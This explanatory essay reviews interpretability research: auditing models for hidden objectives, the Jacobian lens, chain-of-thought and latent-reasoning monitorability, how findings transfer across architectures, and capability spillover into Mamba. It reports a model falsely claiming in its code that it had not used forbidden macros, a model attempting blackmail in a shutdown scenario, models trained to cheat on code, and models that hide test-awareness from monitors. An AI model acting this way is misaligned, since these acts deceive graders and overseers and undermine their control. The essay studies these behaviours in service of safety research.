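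Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used macros in a task that forbade them and added a line to its code claiming it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A careful reader of the code could have caught the false claim, though perhaps not the reason for it.

### Words the model doesn't say

In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presented a method that takes fewer resources. "Global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. The paper argues that language models have a small set of internal representations that play a similar role, and that models can report on these representations and reason with them. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

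The tool is called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change in the activations there would change the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output at some point. The averaging is meant to remove anything specific to one prompt.

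Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", and also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the model's activations, it attempted blackmail in 13.

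Reading the model's reasoning, a black-box method, would have given part of this warning. In 71% of the unaltered runs, the model wrote that the situation was a test, so a reader would have known not to trust its good behaviour. The intervention added an estimate of what the model might do if it didn't suspect a test. A more realistic scenario might reveal the same thing, but it is hard to know when a scenario is realistic enough.

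The lens also detected the objective from Anthropic's 2025 game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and never in a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't might overlook them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens as an auditing tool by giving it to an AI agent that had to judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. On four of the six transcripts, the agent did about as well as one using natural language autoencoders. But the correct answers came from the earlier study of natural language autoencoders, so the test mostly shows that the two white-box tools agree. It didn't compare either agent with one that read only the transcripts.

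### Why absence is harder to prove

One clear example is enough to show that a model deceives people, but to show that it doesn't, an auditor has to rule out every form of deception, in every situation, everywhere in the network it could appear. If a tool finds no deception, there may be none, or the tool may have failed to detect it.

A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model has a probability p of hiding a dangerous objective, an audit catches such an objective with probability d, and there are no false alarms. A discovery raises the probability to 1. A clean audit lowers it to

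p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p, the probability that a model has a dangerous objective before the audit, is 10%. If the audit catches 58% of dangerous objectives, the best overall success rate on AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability to 4.5%. If it catches 22.2%, the average across tools on the benchmark's hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to 8.0%. To lower it to 0.1%, the audit would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous objectives. No method here comes close to that rate, even on flaws that researchers planted.

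Repeating the audit with the same tool helps less than independent attempts would, because the attempts share the tool's blind spots. If each attempt succeeds 15% of the time, ten independent attempts would have an 80% chance of at least one success. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this, so there is little reason to expect much from running them again.

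In several experiments, interpretability methods missed something that the researchers could identify only because they already knew the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found mentions of reward models when they read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located the concept, but not when they read a layer two-thirds of the way through. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, and the lens showed words like "fraud" and "secretly" on ordinary coding prompts but no signal on other prompts. An auditor who chose the wrong layer or the wrong topic would have honestly reported finding no problem.

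The tool can also fail to put into words what it receives. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether activations contain a concept from whether an oracle can express it. The title refers to blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have been trained further. An oracle that never mentions deception might have such a blind spot.

Gurnee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that monitoring the words their lens shows is enough. Well-practised behaviour seems to bypass the representations the lens reads, much as a person can drive a familiar route without thinking about it, and practised deception might do the same. The lens can also miss a plan that no single word describes.

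### Reading the reasoning instead

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the main alternative to interpretability as evidence about what a model is doing. It takes almost no effort to read, and a monitor can use it without access to the model's activations, but it may leave out important parts of the model's reasoning.

Whether a model suspects it is being tested is a good case for comparing the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the transcript if any token's description referred to being tested. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also counted 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

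Nobody can directly observe what situation the model thought it was in, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards representing a test. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not reading it as a literal probability. The researchers also concede that asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might work as well, although a deceptive model could lie.

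On the blackmail test the ranking was reversed. The model's chain of thought mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. Those mentions were a small part of a long answer, so the random sample of tokens mostly missed them. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside them didn't include the suspicion. Replacing the chain of thought with the newer tool would therefore have made a monitor less likely to detect it.

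OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, was less monitorable than before. If this continues in later models, methods that work on activations will become more valuable, because the easier alternative of reading the chain of thought will be less reliable. But the new methods may not fully replace it. The Jacobian lens looks for words the model is inclined to say, and natural language autoencoders have to express everything in ordinary language. If models come to do more of their reasoning in a form that is hard to put into words, the chain of thought and the tools that turn activations into text could both become less informative.

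### What the field should aim for

In his 2023 critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that some other method would probably do better at nearly anything interpretability might be used for. He later partly withdrew this, saying that progress with sparse autoencoders and steering had made him more hopeful, but he didn't change his view of what the community should prioritise. The comparisons with simple probes weaken the case for hope based on sparse autoencoders, and the AuditBench results fit his original claim fairly well. The best counterexample to that claim is the hidden-objective audit without training data, which had a success rate of 15% or less.

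Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He didn't think black-box methods would either. He wanted to use interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of defence.

How much a layer adds depends on whether it catches what the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of dangerous models and an internal method catches 20%. If the two fail independently, together they catch 68%. The total stays at 60% if the internal method catches only models that the tests also catch, and rises to 80% if it catches only models they miss. Hardly anyone reports this overlap, though it matters more to Nanda's argument than either success rate. The regulation sceptic on AuditBench is a discouraging example, since black-box tools found it at least as often as any internal tool.

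Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that researchers can reduce a large network to mechanisms. He compares it to complex systems such as the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from so many weak interactions that no short explanation of the parts will predict the whole. He would rather study high-level representations and how to control them. The limited reach of circuit tracing is consistent with his view. But an auditor can find one incriminating representation without a complete explanation of the network, and probes and steering are close to what Hendrycks recommends. His argument therefore applies to reverse-engineering whole networks but not to most auditing work.

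Nanda's team had moved in a similar direction by the end of 2025. In what it called a pragmatic approach, researchers start from a safety problem, try the simplest method first and judge success on a task that people care about. This guards against a failing of the field, which spent years improving sparse autoencoders before anyone compared them carefully with probes.

Critics of the pragmatic approach, such as Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, still want to understand networks completely. A model that shares its developers' goals can look the same in every test as one that behaves well only while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave, and researchers would have to understand the mechanism to tell them apart. The pragmatic approach also depends on tasks with known answers, which nobody has for the most capable models.

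Only something close to a complete account of a network could rule out deception, because proving absence is difficult. This supports the critics' view of what would be needed, but it doesn't show that such an account is possible. Potts's advice to rely on behavioural tests until they start to fail fits the evidence better than either extreme. But some models recognise that they are being tested without writing this down, which suggests that some of those tests are already failing.

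## Whether findings carry over when AI architectures change

Researchers developed nearly all of these interpretability tools on transformers. If powerful AI has a different architecture, some of today's results will be useless, and that risk grows the later powerful AI arrives. The results, the tools, and the expertise in using them would carry over to different degrees.

### Four things that might carry over

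A specific finding describes one trained model. For example, circuit tracing showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identifies the state as Texas and then answers Austin. Such a finding may stop applying even if the architecture stays the same, because a new training run produces new weights, and the same feature may be in a different place or missing.

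A general finding describes a pattern that recurs across models. For example, networks tend to represent features as directions, and a feature's strength is how far the activations extend along its direction. Linear probes and steering depend on this. Another example is the induction head, which is part of a mechanism for continuing repeated text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches "Mrs" again, one attention head has already attached to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to find what followed the earlier "Mrs", and makes "Dalloway" a likely next word. This mechanism has also inspired new architectures. A general finding does not carry over to new networks that solve the same problem in another way.

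A method fails if a network lacks a part the method uses, or breaks an assumption behind its mathematics. A linear probe needs only activations and labelled examples, so it should run on almost any network. Circuit tracing replaces MLP neurons with features, so a network without MLPs would need a new version of the method. Software breaks more easily than the method it implements, since code that records attention heads has nothing to record in a network without attention. But rewriting code is much easier than inventing a method.

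Researchers' skill includes knowing which controls expose a misleading result, such as leaving out whole countries when testing a probe for location. The field loses this skill if experienced people leave, and the skill becomes less useful if new systems need a different kind of experiment. This skill is hard to measure, but researchers' quick work on the Mamba architecture is an encouraging sign. Mamba appeared in December 2023, and by April 2024 researchers had tried three transformer methods on it.

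### Transformer methods on recurrent networks

Attention lets a transformer go back to any earlier token, which becomes expensive in long texts. A recurrent network instead takes in one token at a time and updates a state, a summary of fixed size. Mamba belongs to a family of recurrent networks called state-space models, and RWKV is another modern recurrent design. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested both in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

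Researchers tested steering on a Mamba model and a transformer of similar size. They took the average difference in activations between answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't, then added it to the activations while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in the Mamba model and 0.20 in the transformer. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, barely changed in either. The researchers also used the tuned lens, which uses each layer's activations to estimate the model's next-token prediction. Its predictions improved from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

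Their remaining test is the most relevant to safety. They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and applied them to hard questions with Bob, to see whether the probes could still find the right answer in the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple probe based on average activations scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. A detector meant to flag the Bob questions as unusual scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.82) than on the transformer (0.85).

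So the transformer methods lost little effectiveness on recurrent networks. All of them read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and recurrent networks have one too. But a recurrent network also keeps information in its state, which transformer tools don't read. When Paulo and colleagues steered the state as well, steering had a slightly larger effect. They didn't test circuit methods, although *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) lists other work that located stored facts in Mamba and traced how information flows between its layers.

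There is a mathematical reason to expect some carry-over. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a result that connects certain state-space models to attention. A simplified version with a state of one number shows the idea. At token t, the network updates its state h from the input x and produces an output y:

h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1) + b(t)·x(t)

y(t) = c(t)·h(t)

If the state starts at zero, substituting the first line into itself again and again gives

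y(t) = sum over s ≤ t of [c(t)·a(t)·a(t−1)···a(s+1)·b(s)]·x(s)

The expression in square brackets is the weight of an earlier token s in the output at t, just as an attention weight is in a transformer. Researchers can calculate these hidden weights and study them in much the same way.

Other methods need more changes to work on a new architecture. Relevance propagation traces an output back to the parts of the input responsible for it. It requires the total relevance to stay constant from layer to layer. In Mamba, the coefficients used to update the model's state depend on the input. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains that this breaks the conservation rule, so the method needs new propagation rules.

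### The universality hypothesis

Methods can carry over to a new architecture even if every network learns something different, but general findings depend on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar things. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that people rarely specify whether "similar" refers to features, the roles of neurons, circuits or algorithms.

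The best evidence across architectures comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), who compared a small transformer, Pythia-160M, with a Mamba model of about the same size in *Towards Universality*. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and ran a million tokens of text through them. For each Pythia feature, they then looked for the Mamba feature whose activity followed it most closely:

ρ(i) = largest value, over all j, of the correlation between v(i) and v(j)

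Comparing feature activity across every token in Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba gave an average similarity of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the shortfall has nothing to do with architecture. The same comparison gave 0.76 between two Pythias trained from different random starts, and 0.81 between two sets of sparse autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. By this measure, switching to Mamba reduced similarity only slightly more than retraining the transformer did.

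The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that is active on a single word or punctuation mark. Complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. An auditor cares more about features such as one for an intention to deceive, which is surely complex, so the average may overstate how similar the features that matter for safety are. Both models were also tiny by current standards and were trained on the same text. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity.

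They also asked how Mamba continues repeated text without attention heads. By swapping in activations from altered text, they traced the behaviour mainly to the state in layer 17 of 24. Like transformers, Mamba combines each token with the one before it, stores the pair, and retrieves it when the first token recurs. But it stores a pair such as "Mrs Dalloway" one position later than a transformer does, while processing the token after "Dalloway". The general finding carried over, but a researcher who checked only the position where a transformer combines the pair would have missed it.

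Other results seem to count against universality. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts. Only 30% of the features were shared. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.81 from Pythia, although that figure is an average correlation rather than a share of matching features. They also found that an older type of sparse autoencoder, similar to the one in the Pythia study, gave more consistent features than the newer type.

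Their result mainly reflects a problem with sparse autoencoders. If two of them trained on the same network find different features, then finding different features in two networks is weak evidence that the networks differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) make the problem look milder in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear in every run carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. The unstable features also tend to lie in the same regions of activation space each time, which suggests that the runs divide the same space in different ways. This is reassuring unless a dangerous feature is rare, because it could then be among the unstable ones.

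Modular addition was once a well-known counterexample to the universality hypothesis, because different networks seemed to learn quite different circuits for it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these networks' representations share the same geometry, so they are not a counterexample after all. This suggests that circuits can look unrelated until researchers find the right way to compare them, though it doesn't prove the hypothesis.

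Agreement between networks can also come from how people build them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how consistently the dimensions of one network's representation reappear in 162 trained vision models. Trained networks scored 0.196 on average and random noise scored 0.030. Untrained networks, which had learned nothing, scored 0.047 against the trained ones but 0.223 against each other. Agreement of that kind might vanish with a new design. In trained networks, the more universal dimensions were much better at predicting activity in a visual area of the brain. This wasn't true of untrained networks, so training seems to add a real kind of agreement.

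*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects evidence of similar representations across networks with different random starts, sizes and architectures, and even between vision and language. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that many representations are shared but argues that systematic differences between brains and artificial networks rule out stronger claims. The more modest claim that networks trained on similar data share many common features seems well supported. The evidence is thinnest for rare and complex features, which matter most in an audit.

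### Hybrids, experts and diffusion

Some newer models combine attention layers with recurrent ones. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention heads in three such hybrids and tested whether they could still find a fact hidden in a long text. With no attention, all three scored 0%, even when the text appeared twice in the prompt. With about 15% of the heads left, retrieval was nearly perfect. In Jamba, the largest of the three, removing all attention lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by about 42 points, but lowered the score on a test of basic language understanding by less than 7.

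This partly helps interpretability, because someone studying retrieval in a hybrid can concentrate on a few attention heads, which researchers already know how to study. But it also shows a limit to universality, since the same kind of layer may learn a different function when the model also has attention, and findings about pure Mamba may not hold in a hybrid. A pure Mamba model retrieves the second half of a repeated phrase from its state, while the Mamba layers inside Jamba couldn't retrieve the hidden fact without attention. The comparison is loose because the tasks aren't identical and switching off attention disturbs every later layer.

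A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The experts still write to the residual stream, so probes and sparse autoencoders should still work there, but researchers now also have to find out what each expert does. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes unusually simple experts that each write in a single direction. About 15% of them specialised in one topic, such as time, places or money. Steering through experts also worked with an ordinary router, but only a specially designed router made their specialities directly readable. The result is better evidence of how designers could make such models readable than of how readable the usual ones are.

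Most language models write from left to right, whereas a diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two diffusion models in *DLM-Scope* and reported that the existing method was "not plug-and-play". They had to choose whether to train the autoencoders on masked or visible tokens, and which tokens to steer at each of 30 steps.

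After these changes, the method worked, and steering was often more effective than in comparable left-to-right models. The steering score measured how strongly the intended concept appeared, with a smaller weight on fluency. In the deepest layer tested, the diffusion model Dream scored up to 0.38 and the left-to-right model Qwen scored −0.02, though Qwen did slightly better in one of the middle layers. Dream may have done better because a diffusion model revises the whole text repeatedly, which gives researchers many chances to intervene.

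### When the computation moves

All of these architectures keep a residual stream that the old tools can read, perhaps after some repair. Other changes move the important computation to places the tools don't cover, such as Mamba's state. These changes are more dangerous because the tools can fail silently. A monitor that reads a model's text will keep running and report no problem if the model does its reasoning elsewhere, whereas software written for attention heads crashes on a network without any, so somebody fixes it.

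Models that reason in hidden states make that failure plausible. A latent reasoning model feeds its final activations back in as its next input instead of writing out a chain of thought. This saves computing power, since a few latent vectors can replace many tokens of text, but it leaves no written reasoning to monitor. Coconut and CODI are two methods for training such models.

So far, the standard tools have worked surprisingly well on latent reasoning models. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a small CODI model on three-step maths problems. The model stored the two intermediate results in the third and fifth of its six latent vectors. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports that CODI stores numbers at even steps and computes at odd ones, which is consistent if one counts from zero, so that the third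 and fifth vectors are steps 2 and 4.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ran a larger test in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They turned each latent vector into its ten most likely tokens and searched these for the numbers of a correct worked solution, in the right order. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the maths problems that the models answered correctly. To check that using ten tokens per vector didn't produce these matches by chance, they also searched for five random solutions to other problems, and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time.

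This search works only when the solution is already known, so the researchers devised another method for cases where it isn't. They guessed which calculation a vector represented, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the stored result changed as the guess implied. In the most readable model, they could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate fell by up to 49 percentage points when they applied the same training method to a larger model. On logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with or without latent reasoning, so there was little to interpret.

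These models may be readable because both training methods start from written solutions and teach the model to compress them. *latent reasoning sprint 1*, a forum post, reports that a lens trained on ordinary text tokens reads CODI's vectors better than a lens trained on the vectors themselves, which suggests that the vectors stay close to the representation of text. A follow-up, *latent reasoning sprint 2*, found that a lens trained on CODI failed on other activations, so the method carried over to a new kind of model but the trained lens did not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that standard tools may not work on models that develop latent reasoning during their initial training, with less guidance from human language.

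Even on current models, some methods show what a vector contains without explaining how the reasoning proceeds. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* that latent-reasoning models hold several candidate lines of reasoning at once. The researchers treated each sequence of vectors as a path through space and measured how sensitive it was to small changes. CODI's paths were stable while Coconut's spread apart, so a technique that works on one may be less reliable on the other.

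Probes avoid some of this difficulty because they don't need to reconstruct the reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer, both for models that wrote out their reasoning and for models that reasoned in hidden states. A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor for both, and the type of task mattered more than whether the reasoning was visible. But they trained the probe on labelled examples of models following hints. Losing the written reasoning would probably hurt monitoring more for a behaviour that nobody has labelled.

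Looped models hide computation in another way, by running the same block of layers several times for each token. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models and found that in six, the first pass already settled 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answer. In one respect, looped models are easier to read than ordinary ones. The model's own output layer can decode every pass, because each pass ends at the same place in the network as the final one.

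The Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes more likely later, does much worse. Olszowiec and colleagues cite earlier work in which it broke down between loops in a family of models called Ouro and worked for only about two passes in another model, Huginn. Later passes matter most in Huginn because its predictions settle most gradually. Only 33% of its tokens were settled after the first pass, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes to reach 90%.

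A more general finding did carry over to looped models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that each pass tends to repeat the stages of processing found in an ordinary network. Someone who knows those stages therefore has a good idea of what to look for in a looped model, even though one of the newest interpretability tools has failed.

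The forum post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that written reasoning will stop being reliable anyway, and that a vector containing a whole thought is easier to interpret than a thought spread over many tokens. The results on CODI and Coconut give this some support. But those models have at most about a billion weights, and the clearest results come from school arithmetic, where researchers already know what a correct solution looks like.

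### What survives three generations

Suppose each new generation of architecture preserves 70% of a finding's usefulness. After three generations, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34, so about a third is left. If methods keep 90% each time, 73% of their usefulness remains. For a body of research whose value is half findings and half methods, the share left after n generations is

U(n) = 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

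This leaves 54% after three generations and 32% after six. The decline slows because methods make up a growing share of what remains, 68% after three generations and 82% after six.

The losses probably won't be so even. If two mild changes each preserve 90% of findings and one drastic change preserves 10%, only 8% remain after all three. Using the average of 63% for each change would give 25%. So one drastic change, such as a move to hidden reasoning that doesn't resemble text, could matter more than a series of small ones.

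None of the experiments measures usefulness, so 70% and 90% are only illustrations. The comparison of features in Pythia and Mamba suggests a much higher figure for common features, since its score of 0.74 is 97% of the 0.76 from retraining alone. Steering suggests a lower one, since the largest effect in Mamba was about 75% of the largest in the transformer. Both tests cover only one change of architecture, in small models. For a particular finding, such as the location of one feature, the figure may be close to zero as soon as a developer trains a new model.

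The 90% rate for methods also depends on somebody making the repairs, as researchers did for Mamba and diffusion models. If experienced people left and only 60% carried over per generation, 22% would remain after three generations, less than for the findings in the first example. Much of the lasting value of researchers' skill may come from keeping that rate high.

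## Whether interpretability speeds up AI capabilities

The design of Mamba, a recurrent network, came partly from interpretability research. Its designers used a toy version of the induction head, the mechanism that continues repeated text in a transformer, to find out what older recurrent networks lacked. This is the best-documented case of capability spillover, in which others use safety research to improve AI performance or efficiency. It is much less clear how much Mamba's improvement depended on interpretability.

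### The argument for spillover

People who think published interpretability research does more harm than good usually argue along these lines:

1. Understanding a system makes it easier to improve.
2. More people work on making AI capable than on making it safe.
3. Making AI more capable is easier than making it safe.
4. So a general insight into neural networks helps capability more than it helps safety.

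In much of science, better understanding leads to improvement, as when better biology led to better medicine. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) gives an example from AI. DeepMind worked out how large a language model should be for a given amount of computing power, and used the rule to train Chinchilla, which outperformed its competitors. But DeepMind found the rule by training many models of different sizes and comparing their results, without looking inside them. The example therefore supports the value of understanding in general, but not of interpretability in particular.

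Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers, pointed out in 2023 that most capability advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. But they thought interpretability might still contribute by directly producing a better network, giving designers the idea for one, or providing tools that let developers test changes faster.

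Capability researchers outnumber safety researchers, so a paper equally useful to both groups benefits capabilities more because more people act on it. But a large field also makes more discoveries without help. When thousands of people are looking for a faster network, an idea they get from interpretability today may be one they would have had next year anyway.

Whether capability is easier than safety, and what would follow if it were, is more contentious. A problem may be easy because it has many solutions, in which case one more adds little. Suppose capability researchers have ten independent approaches to a problem, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97.2%, and an eleventh approach raises it only to 98.0%. If safety researchers have a single approach with a 5% chance of working, a second independent approach with the same chance raises their total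 to 9.75%. An insight that gave each group one more approach would therefore add less than 1 percentage point for capability and almost 5 for safety.

This reply works well when people need only one solution, but many capability gains accumulate. A method that cuts training costs by 20% can still do so for a laboratory that already has ten other ways of saving money. The reply therefore applies better to whether anyone can build a usable network for long texts than to how cheap AI becomes.

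Even a general insight that helps capability more than safety can be worth publishing. If it brought powerful AI forward by a week but also made a dangerous kind of deception detectable, that would probably be a good trade. The argument also applies only to general insights. A test for deception does little to help someone design a faster network, so the balance depends on what researchers study and whom they tell.

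### From induction heads to H3

In March 2022, Anthropic published *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt.

Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) drew on this work to find out why state-space models were worse than transformers at language. State-space models handle long sequences efficiently, so a version that was good at language would be valuable. Fu and colleagues gave small models two exercises, and credited the induction-heads paper with the idea that skills like the ones these exercises test account for most in-context learning.

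In the induction exercise, a special symbol appears once within a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to give the letter that followed its first appearance. Associative recall requires the model to remember several pairs at once. Given the sequence "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer 2, because 2 followed the earlier a. Language often requires something similar, for example when a story gives a character's surname once and a reader has to recall it later.

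Attention solved both exercises perfectly. Two older state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 86% and 78% on associative recall, but 36% and 7% on induction, where guessing gives 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare tokens in different parts of the text.

They built a new layer, H3, to supply both. Like attention, it computes three signals from each token, called the query Q, the key K and the value V. In simplified form, it combines them as

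output(t) = Q(t) · M[K(t−1) · V(t)]

Here M is a long-term memory that sums its inputs over the whole text. Suppose part of the layer has learned to detect the letter a. When the model reads 2, the previous token was a, so the product K · V is large and 2 enters the memory. When it reads 4, the previous token was c, so the product is near zero and adds almost nothing to the memory. When a appears again at the end, Q is large and the layer outputs the stored 2. H3 scored 99.8% on associative recall and 100% on the induction exercise.

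The improvement carried over to real text. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million weights on web pages and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. H3 reached 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the transformer with 19.6.

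### Why long texts become cheaper

Attention compares each token with every token before it. A text of N tokens needs about N²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the work. Training a model on whole books or long recordings is therefore expensive.

The memory in a state-space model like H3 gives an earlier input a weight that depends only on how long ago it appeared:

y(t) = sum over s ≤ t of f(t − s) · x(s)

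Computing this sum directly would also take about N² steps. But the same weights f apply at every position, so the sum is a convolution, and a Fourier transform of both sequences turns it into multiplication at each frequency. Transforming the sequences, multiplying them and transforming back takes about N log N steps.

For 65,536 tokens, N² is about 4.3 billion, while N times the base-2 logarithm of N is about 1 million, so the theoretical speedup is a factor of about 4,000. Real speedups are much smaller because graphics chips are very fast at the kind of arithmetic that attention uses. Fu and colleagues had to write special software, FlashConv, to make H3 run efficiently, and interpretability did not contribute to that part of the work.

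### Hyena and Mamba

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalized H3 by letting the designer choose how many times to alternate long convolutions with multiplications. It drew on interpretability more openly than H3 did, taking its test tasks from work on mechanistic interpretability and using them to identify three properties of attention worth copying. Attention changes how it mixes tokens depending on the text, can connect any two tokens however far apart, and needs no extra weights to handle a longer text.

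At 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. The new operation was twice as fast as highly optimized attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at about 64,000. Poli and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgements that the work would not have been possible without, among other things, research on the mechanisms of transformers. Their choice of tasks also shows this influence, so the acknowledgement was more than a courtesy.

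*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) addressed a remaining weakness of earlier state-space models, which update their memory by the same rule for every token. If the memory keeps 90% of its content at each step, only 12% of an important item is left after 20 tokens of filler. Making the memory fade more slowly preserves more of the item, but also more of the filler.

In Mamba, the current token determines how much of the memory the model keeps and how much it adds. The model can preserve all of its memory while it reads filler, then overwrite its memory when it reads an important token. Gu and Dao call this selection, and they motivated it with the induction exercise and with selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce the important tokens from a sequence and leave out the irrelevant ones scattered between them.

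Selection makes the weights change with the text, so the fast method for convolutions no longer works. Gu and Dao instead wrote an algorithm that updates the state efficiently on graphics chips, with total work that grows in proportion to N. Their model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

Mamba could still do the induction exercise on sequences of more than a million tokens, but that exercise requires the model to remember very little. A state of fixed size can't hold an arbitrarily long passage, so a model that relies on one will fail a copying task that is long enough. Researchers have continued to study this weakness. For example, *Zoology* (2023) measures recall in efficient language models and cites H3, Hyena and the induction-heads paper.

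### How the forecast turned out

When safety researchers discussed H3 in 2023, the person who raised it thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become state of the art. H3 and Hyena would therefore do little to shorten timelines, although they showed that spillover could happen. Chan had also argued that such advances were very unlikely to improve the best models. After reading the Mamba paper, he thought that argument was much weaker and called this line of work the strongest evidence that interpretability had concrete effects on capabilities.

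Companies have since released hybrids as ordinary commercial models. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both launched in late 2025, combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from early 2026, combines attention with a related kind of recurrent layer. The forecast was right that H3 and Hyena would not replace the transformer, but the models descended from them have been more successful than it predicted. It is hard to know whether the best models use such layers, because their developers mostly keep the architectures secret.

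### How much credit interpretability deserves

An acknowledgement is good evidence that earlier work influenced later work, but weak evidence that the later work would have been delayed or never done without it. Hobbhahn and Chan reported that the designers of two new architectures had confirmed that the induction-heads work was a core motivation, so the designers did not cite it merely as a formality. But they also had other sources for the same ideas.

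Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper unrelated to reverse-engineering transformers, and also drew on linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires. Selective copying is a modified version of another older task. Gu and Dao connect selection to the gates of older recurrent networks, which also control what a network remembers, and they cite earlier attempts at special cases of the idea. Testing networks on toy tasks was already common. These precedents make it quite plausible that someone would have built something like Mamba without the induction-heads paper.

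The three architectures also aren't independent cases. Tri Dao worked on all of them, and several of the researchers who built H3 also built Hyena. Albert Gu, who designed Mamba with Dao, discussed H3's design with its creators. One small group used the same interpretability paper repeatedly, so the case is weak evidence of how often such papers influence designers in general.

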